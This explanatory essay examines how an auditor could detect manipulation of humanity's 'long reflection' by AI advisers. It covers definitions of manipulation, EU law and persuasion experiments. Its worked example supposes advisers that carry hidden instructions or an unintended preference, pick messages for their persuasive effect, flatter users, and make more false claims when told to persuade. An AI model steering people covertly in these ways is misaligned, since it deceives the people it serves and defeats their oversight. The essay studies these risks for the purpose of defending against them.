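# Auditing humanity's long reflection for manipulation by AI advisers and interested parties

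## The long reflection and the proposal to audit it

The long reflection is a proposed future period in which humanity, safe from extinction and comparable disasters, would work out what it ultimately values before making irreversible choices. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. AI systems would very likely advise the participants by informing them, arguing with them, summarising their views and mediating between them. These advisers could also push people towards a conclusion, so some people have asked whether an auditor, who might be a person, an institution or another AI, could examine the deliberation and certify that it was free of manipulation.

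### A pause before irreversible choices

Ord sets out the idea in *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He puts that risk at one in six over the next hundred years, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten. His strategy therefore begins with reaching what he calls existential security, where the risk is low and stays low. The long reflection comes next, and humanity acts on its conclusions only afterwards. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he compared this sequence to putting out the fires and fitting alarms and sprinklers before deciding how to use the resources saved.

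*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, quotes Ord on the purpose of the reflection. Ideally, people would find the true answer about which future is best. If moral questions have no true answers, they would look for "the answer we would converge to under an ideal process of reflection". If even ideal reflection left them divided, they would seek the future that best reconciled their views, perhaps through a bargain that divides the galaxies among people with different worldviews.

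MacAskill's case for the long reflection starts from past moral error. Aristotle thought harder about ethics than almost anyone of his time and still defended slavery, so people today should expect to be making equally serious mistakes. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early statements, including a 2018 interview in which he imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He argued that for a civilisation that may last billions of years, this is like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

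There is no agreed length for the long reflection. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* gives figures from "centuries (or more)" up to millions of years. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog expects it to take less time, because AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans alone would in a thousand. The same blogger notes that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan. A shorter reflection would probably be harder to audit, because the more of the thinking AI systems do, and the faster they do it, the less of it any human can check by reading.

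MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, "viatopia". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as an intermediate state from which society is heading towards one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes collective deliberation structured so that better arguments win over time, which is close to what an auditor would have to verify.

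Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes a similar pause but is more specific about how humanity reaches it. He begins with an "acute risk period", in which anyone who works out how to build a sufficiently general AI could destroy the world with it. This period ends when somebody uses an AI to perform a "pivotal act", an intervention drastic enough to stop everyone else from destroying the world with AI. The "stable period" follows and lasts until humanity has figured out how to make the long-term future go well. Bensinger likens it to the long reflection but thinks the lengths usually suggested are far too long. If researchers could run emulations of human brains at high speed, he expects a few calendar years to be enough.

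The route matters to an audit because whoever performs a pivotal act enters the stable period with enormous power and, quite possibly, views about how it should end. That makes them an obvious *interested party*, meaning anyone who gains from a particular conclusion and can affect the process. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* recommends ending the danger through many acts by many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. This would spread the power more widely but give the auditor more parties to watch.

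The EA Forum entry credits the economist Robin Hanson and Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* with an objection to the whole sequence. To reduce existential risk almost to zero, humanity would have to make large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space colonisation and cognitive enhancement, which are the questions the reflection was supposed to decide. If the objection holds, an audit that starts when the reflection officially begins is too late, because anyone who wanted to steer the outcome could do so during the preparations.

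### Why judge the process

Bensinger's account suggests that the AI available at the end of a long reflection might be unfit for the simplest check on the conclusion, which is to ask the AI whether the proposed future is good. He separates two levels of alignment, the work of making an AI reliably do what its makers intend. At the lower level, people can safely give a powerful AI a bounded task, such as placing two strawberries that are identical down to the cells on a plate. At the upper level, they can trust an AI to carry out something like "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for acting on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Bensinger considers the upper level far harder to reach and expects humanity to end the acute danger with an AI of the lower kind. Even if that AI were superhuman at its task, people could still lack grounds to trust its judgement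 of a civilisation's future.

*Limited AI* here means a system that people trust with a narrow task but that is either unable to judge which future is good or not trusted to do so. The limit concerns trust at least as much as skill. A language model may discuss ethics fluently, but nobody has a set of known correct answers to check its verdicts against.

Population ethics shows how much depends on the missing answer key. Bentham's Bulldog contrasts totalism, which values a population by its total welfare, with critical-level views, which count only the welfare above some threshold and subtract any shortfall below it. For a future of a billion people who each have a welfare of 0.5, totalism gives a score of plus 500 million, while a critical-level view with a threshold of 1 gives minus 500 million. An AI that calls this future good has already made the choice between theories that people wanted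 to make through the reflection.

MacAskill would keep the choice with humans. In another 2018 interview that MichaelA quotes, he calls it reckless to tell very capable AIs to find out what is right and then do it, though he is sympathetic to the view that moral truths exist. He would have AIs do moral philosophy and supply arguments, leave the judgments to people, and perhaps transfer decisions to AIs gradually over a very long time. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues instead that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Even then, somebody would have to establish that the AIs' reflection went well, so an audit would still be needed.

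The proposal is therefore to judge how people reached a conclusion, not the conclusion itself. An appeal court can similarly quash a verdict because someone bribed the jury, without deciding whether the defendant was guilty. An auditor who has no idea whether a proposal is good might still discover that the advisers had hidden the best arguments against it. A related line of thought favours keeping humans safe and then listening to them. Ord's fallback position also gives auditing the process some philosophical support. If no moral truth exists and the right answer is whatever people would converge on under an ideal process, then a defect in the process makes the answer defective too.

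That support is weaker than it looks. A deliberation can be free of manipulators and still go badly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that many forces act on what people believe and that the best moral arguments are one of them, "a weak force, unfortunately". Removing the manipulators would leave fashion, self-interest and habit in place. Dai raises a more basic doubt in *Wei Dai's Shortform*. He suspects that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. If he is right, a limited AI cannot audit the process for much the same reason that it cannot judge the outcome. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what counts as manipulation, which people dispute.

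### Deliberation, competition and persuasion

An audit would protect what Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls *deliberation*, by which he means people thinking about what they want, learning about the world and from one another, resolving disagreements, and finding better ways to do these things. Deliberation lets people become who they want to be. He contrasts it with *competition*, which includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, managing political campaigns, running advertisements and fighting wars. Competition rewards whatever wins, so it pushes people to delegate to the first AI available and to adopt the ideologies that spread best.

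Christiano wants to decouple deliberation from competition, so that competition continues without affecting the conclusions people reach. A complete pause in competition would also protect deliberation, but he thinks this would be hard to achieve because it would have to halt military conflict and any economic development that could give one side an advantage later. In his preferred version, two people, Alice and Bob, each delegate to an AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob think at their own pace. When they know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gathered.

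The scheme depends on AIs doing what their owners intend. If the AIs are misaligned, Alice's best way to compete may be to empower ones that seek influence for themselves, and society's values would then drift towards whatever goals the most competent AIs pursue.

Persuasion blurs the division between deliberation and competition even when the AIs are aligned. Alice cannot learn from Bob without letting him influence her, and hearing a good argument from someone who takes it seriously is part of deliberation. But the conversation also gives Bob competitive motives to filter what he tells her, mislead her or play on her fears. He also has a motive to become smarter faster than she does, even if he has to rely on an AI he has little reason to trust. A rule against persuasion could not separate deliberation from competition, because it would end the deliberation too.

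Christiano has no clean answer. Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, but then neither learns from the other, and either may come back as an adversary. They could instead agree not to manipulate each other, but they would need a definition of manipulation and a way to detect breaches. An audit would provide the detection. Dai replied to Christiano that almost nobody was working on how to define or enforce such norms. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half, while Christiano put the loss at around 20 per cent. Neither had much basis for his number, but even the lower estimate would be a great loss.

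Christiano himself sees a drawback to decoupling. Competition currently weeds out some groups whose thinking has gone badly wrong, and a sheltered group might never discover its mistake. An audit for manipulation would not replace competition in this role, since a community can sincerely talk itself into nonsense without anyone manipulating it.

### A running example and four threats

Suppose that 100,000 people are deciding whether to adopt an irreversible proposal, X. They deliberate in 1,000 panels of 100, each with its own AI adviser. Each person's opinion is scored from 0 (complete opposition to X) to 1 (complete support). At the end, an auditor must issue or refuse a *certificate*, which states that the process met a specified standard and gives the chances of error.

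Nobody has run or certified a long reflection, so the evidence comes from smaller, present-day cases. Results from people talking to current AI models for minutes or weeks may not carry over to far more capable advisers and a debate that lasts for generations.

The auditor in the example has four threats to look for. One is an adviser with its own aim. Suppose all 1,000 advisers are copies of one model, and training has left that model with a preference for X that its developer neither intended nor noticed. If each adviser raises the scores in its panel by 0.02, hardly any participants will notice, but the average across all 100,000 people will also rise by 0.02, which could be enough to change a close decision. Because no human asked for this, there may be no instruction or payment for the auditor to find.

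An interested party that uses an adviser leaves evidence of human involvement. A government, company or movement that wants X might give some of the advisers hidden instructions, or control which documents they retrieve. The model's developer may also be an interested party, and it has the easiest access. A party that reaches only some of the panels has to move each of those panels further. If it reaches 50 panels, or 5,000 people, it must move them by an average of 0.2 to shift the overall average by 0.01. Selecting the inputs to a deliberation in order to move it towards a chosen conclusion is *steering*, whether the aim is the adviser's own or that of someone using it. Steering counts as manipulation only if it is illegitimate by the auditor's standard.

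A helpful adviser can also corrupt people's values by accident, even if it has no stake in X and nobody has tampered with it. It may have learned that people like agreement, and so confirm each participant's first inclination until it becomes a conviction. Or it may supply striking new arguments faster than anyone can absorb them. Christiano wants people to take moral change slowly for this sort of reason, so that they never lose their footing. An auditor who looks for a motive will find none, and the participants may be delighted with the adviser.

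*Structural distortion*, finally, is an unintended shift in collective conclusions caused by how the process is built. It may occur even when every conversation passes inspection. If one model writes the summaries for all 1,000 panels and tends to drop a certain kind of objection, the panels may seem to agree independently when their agreement has a shared cause. Recruitment can also distort the conclusions. *Reading List Preview* raises the worry that a long reflection would attract people who enjoy reflecting, and that they might come to see disagreement as a failure to reflect. If the 100,000 participants volunteered, their average score could differ from everyone else's before they consulted an adviser.

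## Deciding what counts as manipulation

An auditor needs a definition of manipulation to search 1,000 panels for it, but philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle wrote and revised in March 2026, covers more than a dozen proposals, including his own. The debate continues in the Journal of Practical Ethics, whose *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists a new paper in which Noggle sets out his theory and another by Shlomo Cohen, who has argued that no set of conditions can define the word. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, the editors of that exchange, De Marco and Davies, promise comments from four more authors in March 2027.

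Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood argues that the word is more useful if it refers to facts about a situation that give people reasons to condemn it. An auditor also needs a definition based on such facts, because nobody can search a conversation log for wrongfulness without knowing which features of the conversation to look for.

### Three messages from an adviser

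The definitions are easier to compare using examples. Suppose X would irreversibly move all of humanity into digital form. One of the advisers has a hidden instruction to raise support for X. It predicts how each possible message would change a participant's score and sends the one that would raise the score most. Over a week, it sends one participant three messages.

The *fact list* states that digital people would not age, would need less energy and could survive the loss of the Earth's biosphere. Even if all of this is true, the list leaves out that nobody knows whether a digital copy of a person would be conscious.

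In the *deathbed appeal*, the adviser announces that it will argue for X by appealing to the participant's feelings. It asks her to remember the last person she watched die, and to imagine that nobody would ever sit at a deathbed again.

In the *rebuttal*, the participant says that X is wrong because it is unnatural, and the adviser replies that spectacles and vaccines are unnatural too, so being unnatural cannot be enough to make something wrong. The adviser's reply is sound, but if the participant had offered an equally weak argument in favour of X, the adviser would not have challenged it.

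### What the main definitions imply

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The fact list counts because the participant takes it for a fair summary. The rebuttal probably counts too, because she can see the argument but cannot see that the adviser corrects only mistakes that hurt X. The deathbed appeal does not count, because the adviser declared its aim and method.

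The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the usual objection to the hidden-influence view, that people call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation even though they are hard to miss. Defenders of the view can accept that such obvious pressure isn't manipulation. Someone who knows that a friend is trying to make her feel guilty can weigh that fact like any other, so the decision is still hers.

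Some experimental evidence suggests that hiddenness matters. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled the model's tactics and explained what its objective might be. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards that objective than those of people without the interface. The effect is large, but it doesn't show that exposure removes only the illegitimate part of an influence. A warning that an adviser is manipulative could also make people discount its good arguments, such as the rebuttal above. The researchers had also picked objectives that they already knew to be harmful, which an auditor of X could not do.

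Awareness also comes in degrees. A participant may not know that an AI is involved, or she may know this but not how developers trained it or how it picks its messages. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that manipulation probably has to be covert, but leaves open which of these kinds of ignorance matter.

Other definitions treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little more than subliminal messages and hypnosis, at least as films portray them. It would exclude the adviser's three messages and all ten of the everyday tactics that open the Encyclopedia entry, which include emotional blackmail and making someone doubt her own judgement. Loosening the definition to cover any non-rational influence brings in the deathbed appeal, but also dressing well for a job interview and graphic warnings about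 smoking.

According to Noggle, a manipulator gets people to make mistakes. In a 1996 paper he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard they can fall short of. A belief may be false, for instance, or an emotion may not suit the situation. His 2025 book, *Manipulation*, extends this to pressure, since someone who gives in to nagging against her better judgement has also made a mistake, though of a different kind. Critics may not accept that pressure always works this way.

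On this account, the fact list is manipulative if it leaves the participant believing that the case for X is stronger than it is. The deathbed appeal is manipulative only if her grief is a bad guide to the question. The rebuttal is not manipulative, because it removed a mistake, but that verdict is harder to defend if the adviser makes a hundred such rebuttals, correcting every error that counts against X and none that counts in favour. Each correction would improve one of her beliefs, so an auditor who checked messages one at a time would pass them all, even though her sense of the overall balance would get worse.

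Michael Klenk looks at the influencer's attitude instead. He argues that manipulators are careless, in that they use a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. The adviser in the example selects its three messages only by their predicted effect on the score, so all of them look manipulative, including the rebuttal. The rebuttal was sound, but the adviser would have sent a fallacy if one had worked better. If the developer had restricted the adviser to sound arguments, the rebuttal might not count as manipulative.

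Klenk's definition suits AI systems because it does not require malice. It also makes the auditor's work harder. An honest adviser could have sent the same rebuttal, word for word, so the auditor cannot tell from the transcript alone whether it was manipulation. The auditor would have to find out how the adviser chose the rebuttal.

Carroll and colleagues wrote specifically about AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They don't offer a single definition. They describe four elements that a definition might include:

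- *Incentive*: changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would have increased the system's reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. This is a claim about patterns of behaviour and does not imply that the system has a mind.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves people worse off.

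Suppose that the auditor requires all four conditions, and that training rewarded the adviser for raising support. The deathbed appeal then does not count as manipulation, because it was open. The fact list and the rebuttal meet the conditions on incentive, intent and covertness, so whether they count depends on whether they cause harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. But whether the participant would be better off without a push towards X depends on whether X is good, and a limited AI is by definition one that people do not trust to judge that.

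If the auditor counted the loss of autonomy as the harm, covert influence would be harmful by definition, and the fourth condition, harm, would be redundant. Without a harm condition, though, the definition could cover a tutoring program that reorders maths exercises so that students learn faster. Such a program has an incentive to change what students believe, but few people would want to ban it.

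| Definition | Fact list | Deathbed appeal | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake | Yes, if it leaves a false picture | Only if grief is a bad guide here | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm together | Only if the push towards X does harm | No | Only if the push towards X does harm |

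An auditor who reads "bypassing" literally would certify a process made up entirely of such messages, while one who follows Klenk would refuse, even if the two agreed on every fact about the case.

The hidden instruction made intent easy to establish in this example. Intent is absent when an adviser flatters people because flattery earned approval in training. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require intention, so their definition would exclude this sort of flattery. Other philosophers say that machines can manipulate in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. For an audit, it seems best to leave intent out of the test and return to it when assigning blame, because the participant's views have shifted by the same amount whether or not anyone meant them to.

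Definitions built around messages also miss a kind of influence that the political scientist William Riker called "heresthetic", arranging a situation so that one's side wins. Gerrymandering is an example. Whoever sets the agenda for the panels could offer them a choice between X and an alternative that almost everyone dislikes. X would then win even if every adviser were scrupulously fair.

### Where values enter

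Several of these verdicts depend on a judgement that the logs don't contain. To find that an adviser exploited a vulnerability, for example, the auditor has to decide what counts as one. Patients seem to be more willing to have an operation when they are told that 90 per cent survive than when they are told that 10 per cent die. Most people would call this a fault, because the two statements report the same fact. Grief is harder to classify. One person may think that sitting at a deathbed gives a better understanding of how bad death is than reading the statistics does. A Stoic would answer that grief makes death look worse than it is, and an auditor that lists grief as a vulnerability is siding with the Stoic.

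Omissions are similarly hard to judge. Every message leaves out almost everything, so an auditor needs some view about what is relevant before it can call an omission misleading. The fact list seems misleading because it leaves out the question of consciousness, which nearly everyone would want to know about. But it also leaves out what various religions teach about the body, and how many more people could exist in digital form. For a totalist, who adds up everyone's welfare, that number may be the most important fact about X, while someone who thinks that merely possible people have no claim to exist would call it a distraction.

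An adviser has to put some fact first, but it can still be criticised for deliberately choosing the one that helps X. The Encyclopedia entry makes a similar point with a story about a crowded train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door. It is hard, however, to say what a fair selection of facts would have contained.

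Finally, what counts as a mistake depends on whose standards are used. Noggle's 1996 account used the influencer's own, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls it influencer-centred. The account works well for Iago, who knows that Othello has no reason to be jealous. But an AI adviser whose training has left it sincerely committed to X could press X by almost any means without trying to cause what it regards as a mistake, so the account would rarely count it as manipulative. Under the objective standard that other philosophers prefer, the auditor would need to know which beliefs and feelings about X are correct, and people want a long reflection because they don't know that yet.

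The remaining candidate is the participant's own considered judgement. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like to be influenced, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of the change. Asking afterwards may be too late, because people who have been won over usually approve of it. An auditor could instead compare a participant's views with those she would have reached without the adviser, perhaps using deliberative polls as the baseline. But people without an adviser may become more polarised or worse informed, and someone has to decide whether the adviser should have let that happen.

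### A standard that takes sides

These choices matter most when they overlap with the question under deliberation. Suppose an adviser tells a devout participant that she will answer to God for abandoning the body he gave her. She is frightened and lowers her score for X.

Someone from her own tradition could say that her fear is appropriate, that the adviser reminded her of the most important consideration, and that a summary without it would have misled her. A secular utilitarian could say that the adviser used a false belief and a fear she acquired in childhood to distract her from the welfare of everyone X would affect. Both can apply Noggle's definition correctly and still disagree about whether she made a mistake, because they disagree about God and about X. The Encyclopedia entry gives a secular example with the same structure, in which making someone feel guilty about a plan may not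 be manipulative if the plan really is seriously immoral.

Suppose that the auditor adopts the utilitarian's classification and the organisers remove such appeals from every panel. If 30,000 of the 100,000 participants would have heard one and lowered their scores by 0.1, the ban raises the average by 0.03. That is more than the 0.02 shift that the secretly biased advisers caused in the running example, and the auditor would record it as the removal of manipulation. Allowing the appeals would not be neutral either, because people would then decide the future in fear of a punishment that the utilitarian believes does not exist.

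Banning every emotional appeal would exclude too much, because moral argument often depends on feeling. People apply the Golden Rule by imagining themselves on the receiving end of what they propose to do, and it would be odd to forbid that in a deliberation about values. Such a ban looks more even-handed because it would also cover the deathbed appeal, but it would favour whichever side can state its case in figures.

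The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a rule that avoids ranking the emotions: persuaders may not appeal to reasons they do not accept or to emotions they do not share. A sincere believer could then appeal to God when persuading another believer, but a cynical politician could not. The rule works poorly for AI advisers. If an adviser has no faith and has never grieved, it may not appeal to faith or grief, and devout participants would get advisers unable to argue in their terms. A developer could train some advisers to profess a religion, but the auditor would then have to decide whether those advisers were sincere.

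The auditor might also start from people's conclusions and suspect manipulation wherever their choices seem strange. Sarah Skwire criticized *Phishing for Phools*, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's book on manipulative selling, for this. She thought the two economists inferred manipulation from choices they would not have made themselves, and that this showed contempt for people poorer than they were. In a long reflection, an auditor who did the same could strike out the views of any group whose values it did not understand.

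### Clear cases and advance agreement

One reply is that an auditor can do useful work without settling any of this. Lies, threats and impersonation are wrong on most views, even if people disagree about why. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) makes this point about two traditions that often clash. Kantians object that manipulation and lies deprive people of agency and insult their dignity. Welfarists, who judge actions by how well people's lives go, object that manipulation and lies replace the choices of the person who knows most about her own life with those of an outsider. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely but thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against the worst forms.

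A ban on clear cases would be worth having, and an auditor could check much of it against records. But it would allow all three test messages, since none of them contains a lie, a threat or a false identity. A capable adviser that knew the rule would have little need to break it. Carroll and colleagues give a simple example of using the truth to influence someone, in which a person is kept off a plane by being told about real, recent crashes.

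Requiring advisers to declare their purpose can enlarge the core. If an adviser must state that it has no preferred conclusion, the hidden instruction to support X makes that statement a lie, and the fact list and the rebuttal become part of a deception. This is probably too small a change to be controversial, yet it lets the core cover a good deal more steering. It does not help with an adviser that steers without being told to, because the developer may not know about the steering and may make the declaration honestly.

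The other reply is that participants could agree on the list of forbidden tactics before anyone proposes X, so that nobody can tailor the list to X. But people would already know their religion and general outlook, and a devout participant could guess how a ban on religious appeals would disadvantage her. A majority could still write its own philosophy into the rules. Advisers would probably help draft the list too, so the drafting would itself need an audit.

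The agreement weakens further over time. If the reflection lasts for generations, most people bound by the standard will have had no part in making it, and advisers will have found methods that no one imagined when it was written. Letting people revise the standard solves this, but by then they will know where they stand on X.

Individual consent could help decide what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that a person can knowingly ask a system to influence her, for example to make her keep practising mathematics. Similarly, a believer might opt in to religious appeals while her neighbour opts out. Each would have less reason to complain, though people who choose only influences they like may never hear the argument that would have changed their minds. An auditor could also apply several definitions of manipulation and report the result under each, so that a reader who rejects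 one can still use the certificate.

### The line in European law

Legislators have had to draw a line despite the philosophical dispute. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, examine the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That version was a draft, not the law in force, but it shows how a legal definition can combine a technique with thresholds. Its main ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

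1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or its effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

A companion clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability, personality traits or economic situation. It applies the same tests of material distortion and significant harm.

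The distortion threshold would exclude much of what an auditor of X should worry about. In the running example, biased advisers raise every score by 0.02. If scores are spread evenly and people vote for X when they are above 0.5, about 2,000 of the 100,000 participants change sides. It would be hard to argue that so small a push appreciably impaired even these people's ability to decide. The draft does mention the behaviour of groups, but the rest of the clause requires that an individual's decision be impaired, while the damage here is to the overall vote.

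The harm threshold makes sense in a law about products, where it exempts advertisements that do only minor harm. Applied to the long reflection, it would require auditors to judge whether the outcome was good, which the audit was supposed to avoid. If humanity chose life in digital form and it turned out well, an adviser that had deceived every participant might have caused no significant harm. The ban would then not apply, though many people would still say that humanity had not made the choice for itself.

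Franklin and colleagues mainly criticise the draft for not defining its key terms precisely. They also object that it protects behaviour but not preferences. A system could distort what people want now and affect what they do only much later, when the connection is hard to trace. In a long reflection, this gap would exempt nearly all manipulation, because participants might spend decades revising their values before acting on them. Franklin and colleagues propose extending the ban to systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. Regulators would then have to decide which changes in a person's preferences are distortions, and the devout participant and the utilitarian would disagree about that.

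## Measuring AI influence against a trusted form of deliberation

An auditor without an agreed definition of manipulation can still compare the advisers' influence with a way of changing people's minds that most people already accept, called the *reference process*. If participants' views on X move roughly as they would have in the reference process, the auditor has some reason to think the advisers did nothing improper. If they move differently, the auditor has something to investigate. The comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether X is good or whether grief is a vulnerability. It is mostly arithmetic, so a limited AI could do it.

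Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried this on six AI models. Their reference process was the deliberative poll.

### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary opinion poll records what people say about questions they may hardly have considered. A deliberative poll tries to find out what they would say if they had considered them properly. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, came up with the method in 1988. According to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe these steps:

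1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and interview its members about the issue.
2. They invite these people to an event, usually a weekend long, and send them a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks the briefing for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups. Random assignment means that most groups contain people who disagree, and trained moderators encourage quiet members and make sure every major argument gets a hearing.
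4. The groups put questions to panels of experts and policymakers who hold competing views.
5. Participants answer the original questions again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

Many polls also interview a separate random sample that does not deliberate, to check that the news didn't cause the change.

Opinions often change substantially. In a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, support rose by 16 percentage points. The share of participants who knew how the proposal would let a prime minister remove the president rose from 16 to 73 per cent. Fishkin and Luskin report that across the polls they analysed, the participants who knew the most by the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change in opinion, while social background explained almost none of it. This is a large part of the case for trusting the method, since it suggests that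 people changed their minds because of what they learned.

### What DeliberationBench found

Hewitt and colleagues took the results of four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023 and recruited 4,088 new US participants to discuss the same proposals with an AI. The 65 proposals covered 12 topics. Some were ordinary political questions, such as a wealth tax or new nuclear plants, but 36 concerned chatbots, including whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with them.

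Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's V3.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. The researchers wanted to measure default behaviour, so they gave the models no instructions except to keep their names and developers secret. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to the same models about travel, which let the researchers separate the effect of discussing a topic from the effect of chatting with an AI.

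Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. If the two sets of shifts were unrelated, an association this strong would appear by chance in about 2% of such studies for the political questions (p = 0.02) and 1% for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the discussions seem to have produced it.

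The standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 in the polls, but after people talked to an AI it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so the discussions may not have caused it. In an unplanned analysis, Hewitt and colleagues also found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the AI conversations (+0.03). They suggest that users may hear more of what they want to hear from a model than from a human opponent, though they did not test this.

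An auditor who looks only at averages will miss differences in how divided a panel ends up. Suppose half a panel starts with a score of 0.4 for X and half with 0.6. A deliberative poll might bring everyone to 0.55, while a flattering adviser might send the first half down to 0.35 and the second half up to 0.75. The average is 0.55 in both cases, but the adviser has left the panel much more divided.

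The six models had very similar effects on participants' views. They differed significantly on only one topic, US emissions targets, and that difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for testing 12 topics. But participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these counts. An auditor may therefore learn little about how an adviser changes people's views by asking how much they like it.

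The similarity would be more reassuring if the experiment could have detected a small bias. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess in line with the reported averages, the standard error of the difference between two models on one topic would be about 0.3. The biased advisers in the running example raise scores by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.2 on this one, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. The models might also share a bias. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which the political biases of different models were highly correlated, and in the running example all 1,000 advisers are copies of the same model, so comparing them would not reveal a bias they share.

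### How far a model can move people when told to

The models in DeliberationBench were not instructed to persuade anyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied 19 models that were, in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political positions. It measured participants' agreement with these positions on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

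A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then had the chatbot send the best of at least 12 candidates. The adviser with the hidden instruction chose its three messages in a similar way. For open-source models, this method added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4. The researchers estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

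The AI tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, using an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and judged 81 per cent accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all settings.

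The false claims may be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. An auditor who catches false claims may therefore leave most of an adviser's influence in place.

The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants discussed one of ten policies by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

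| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

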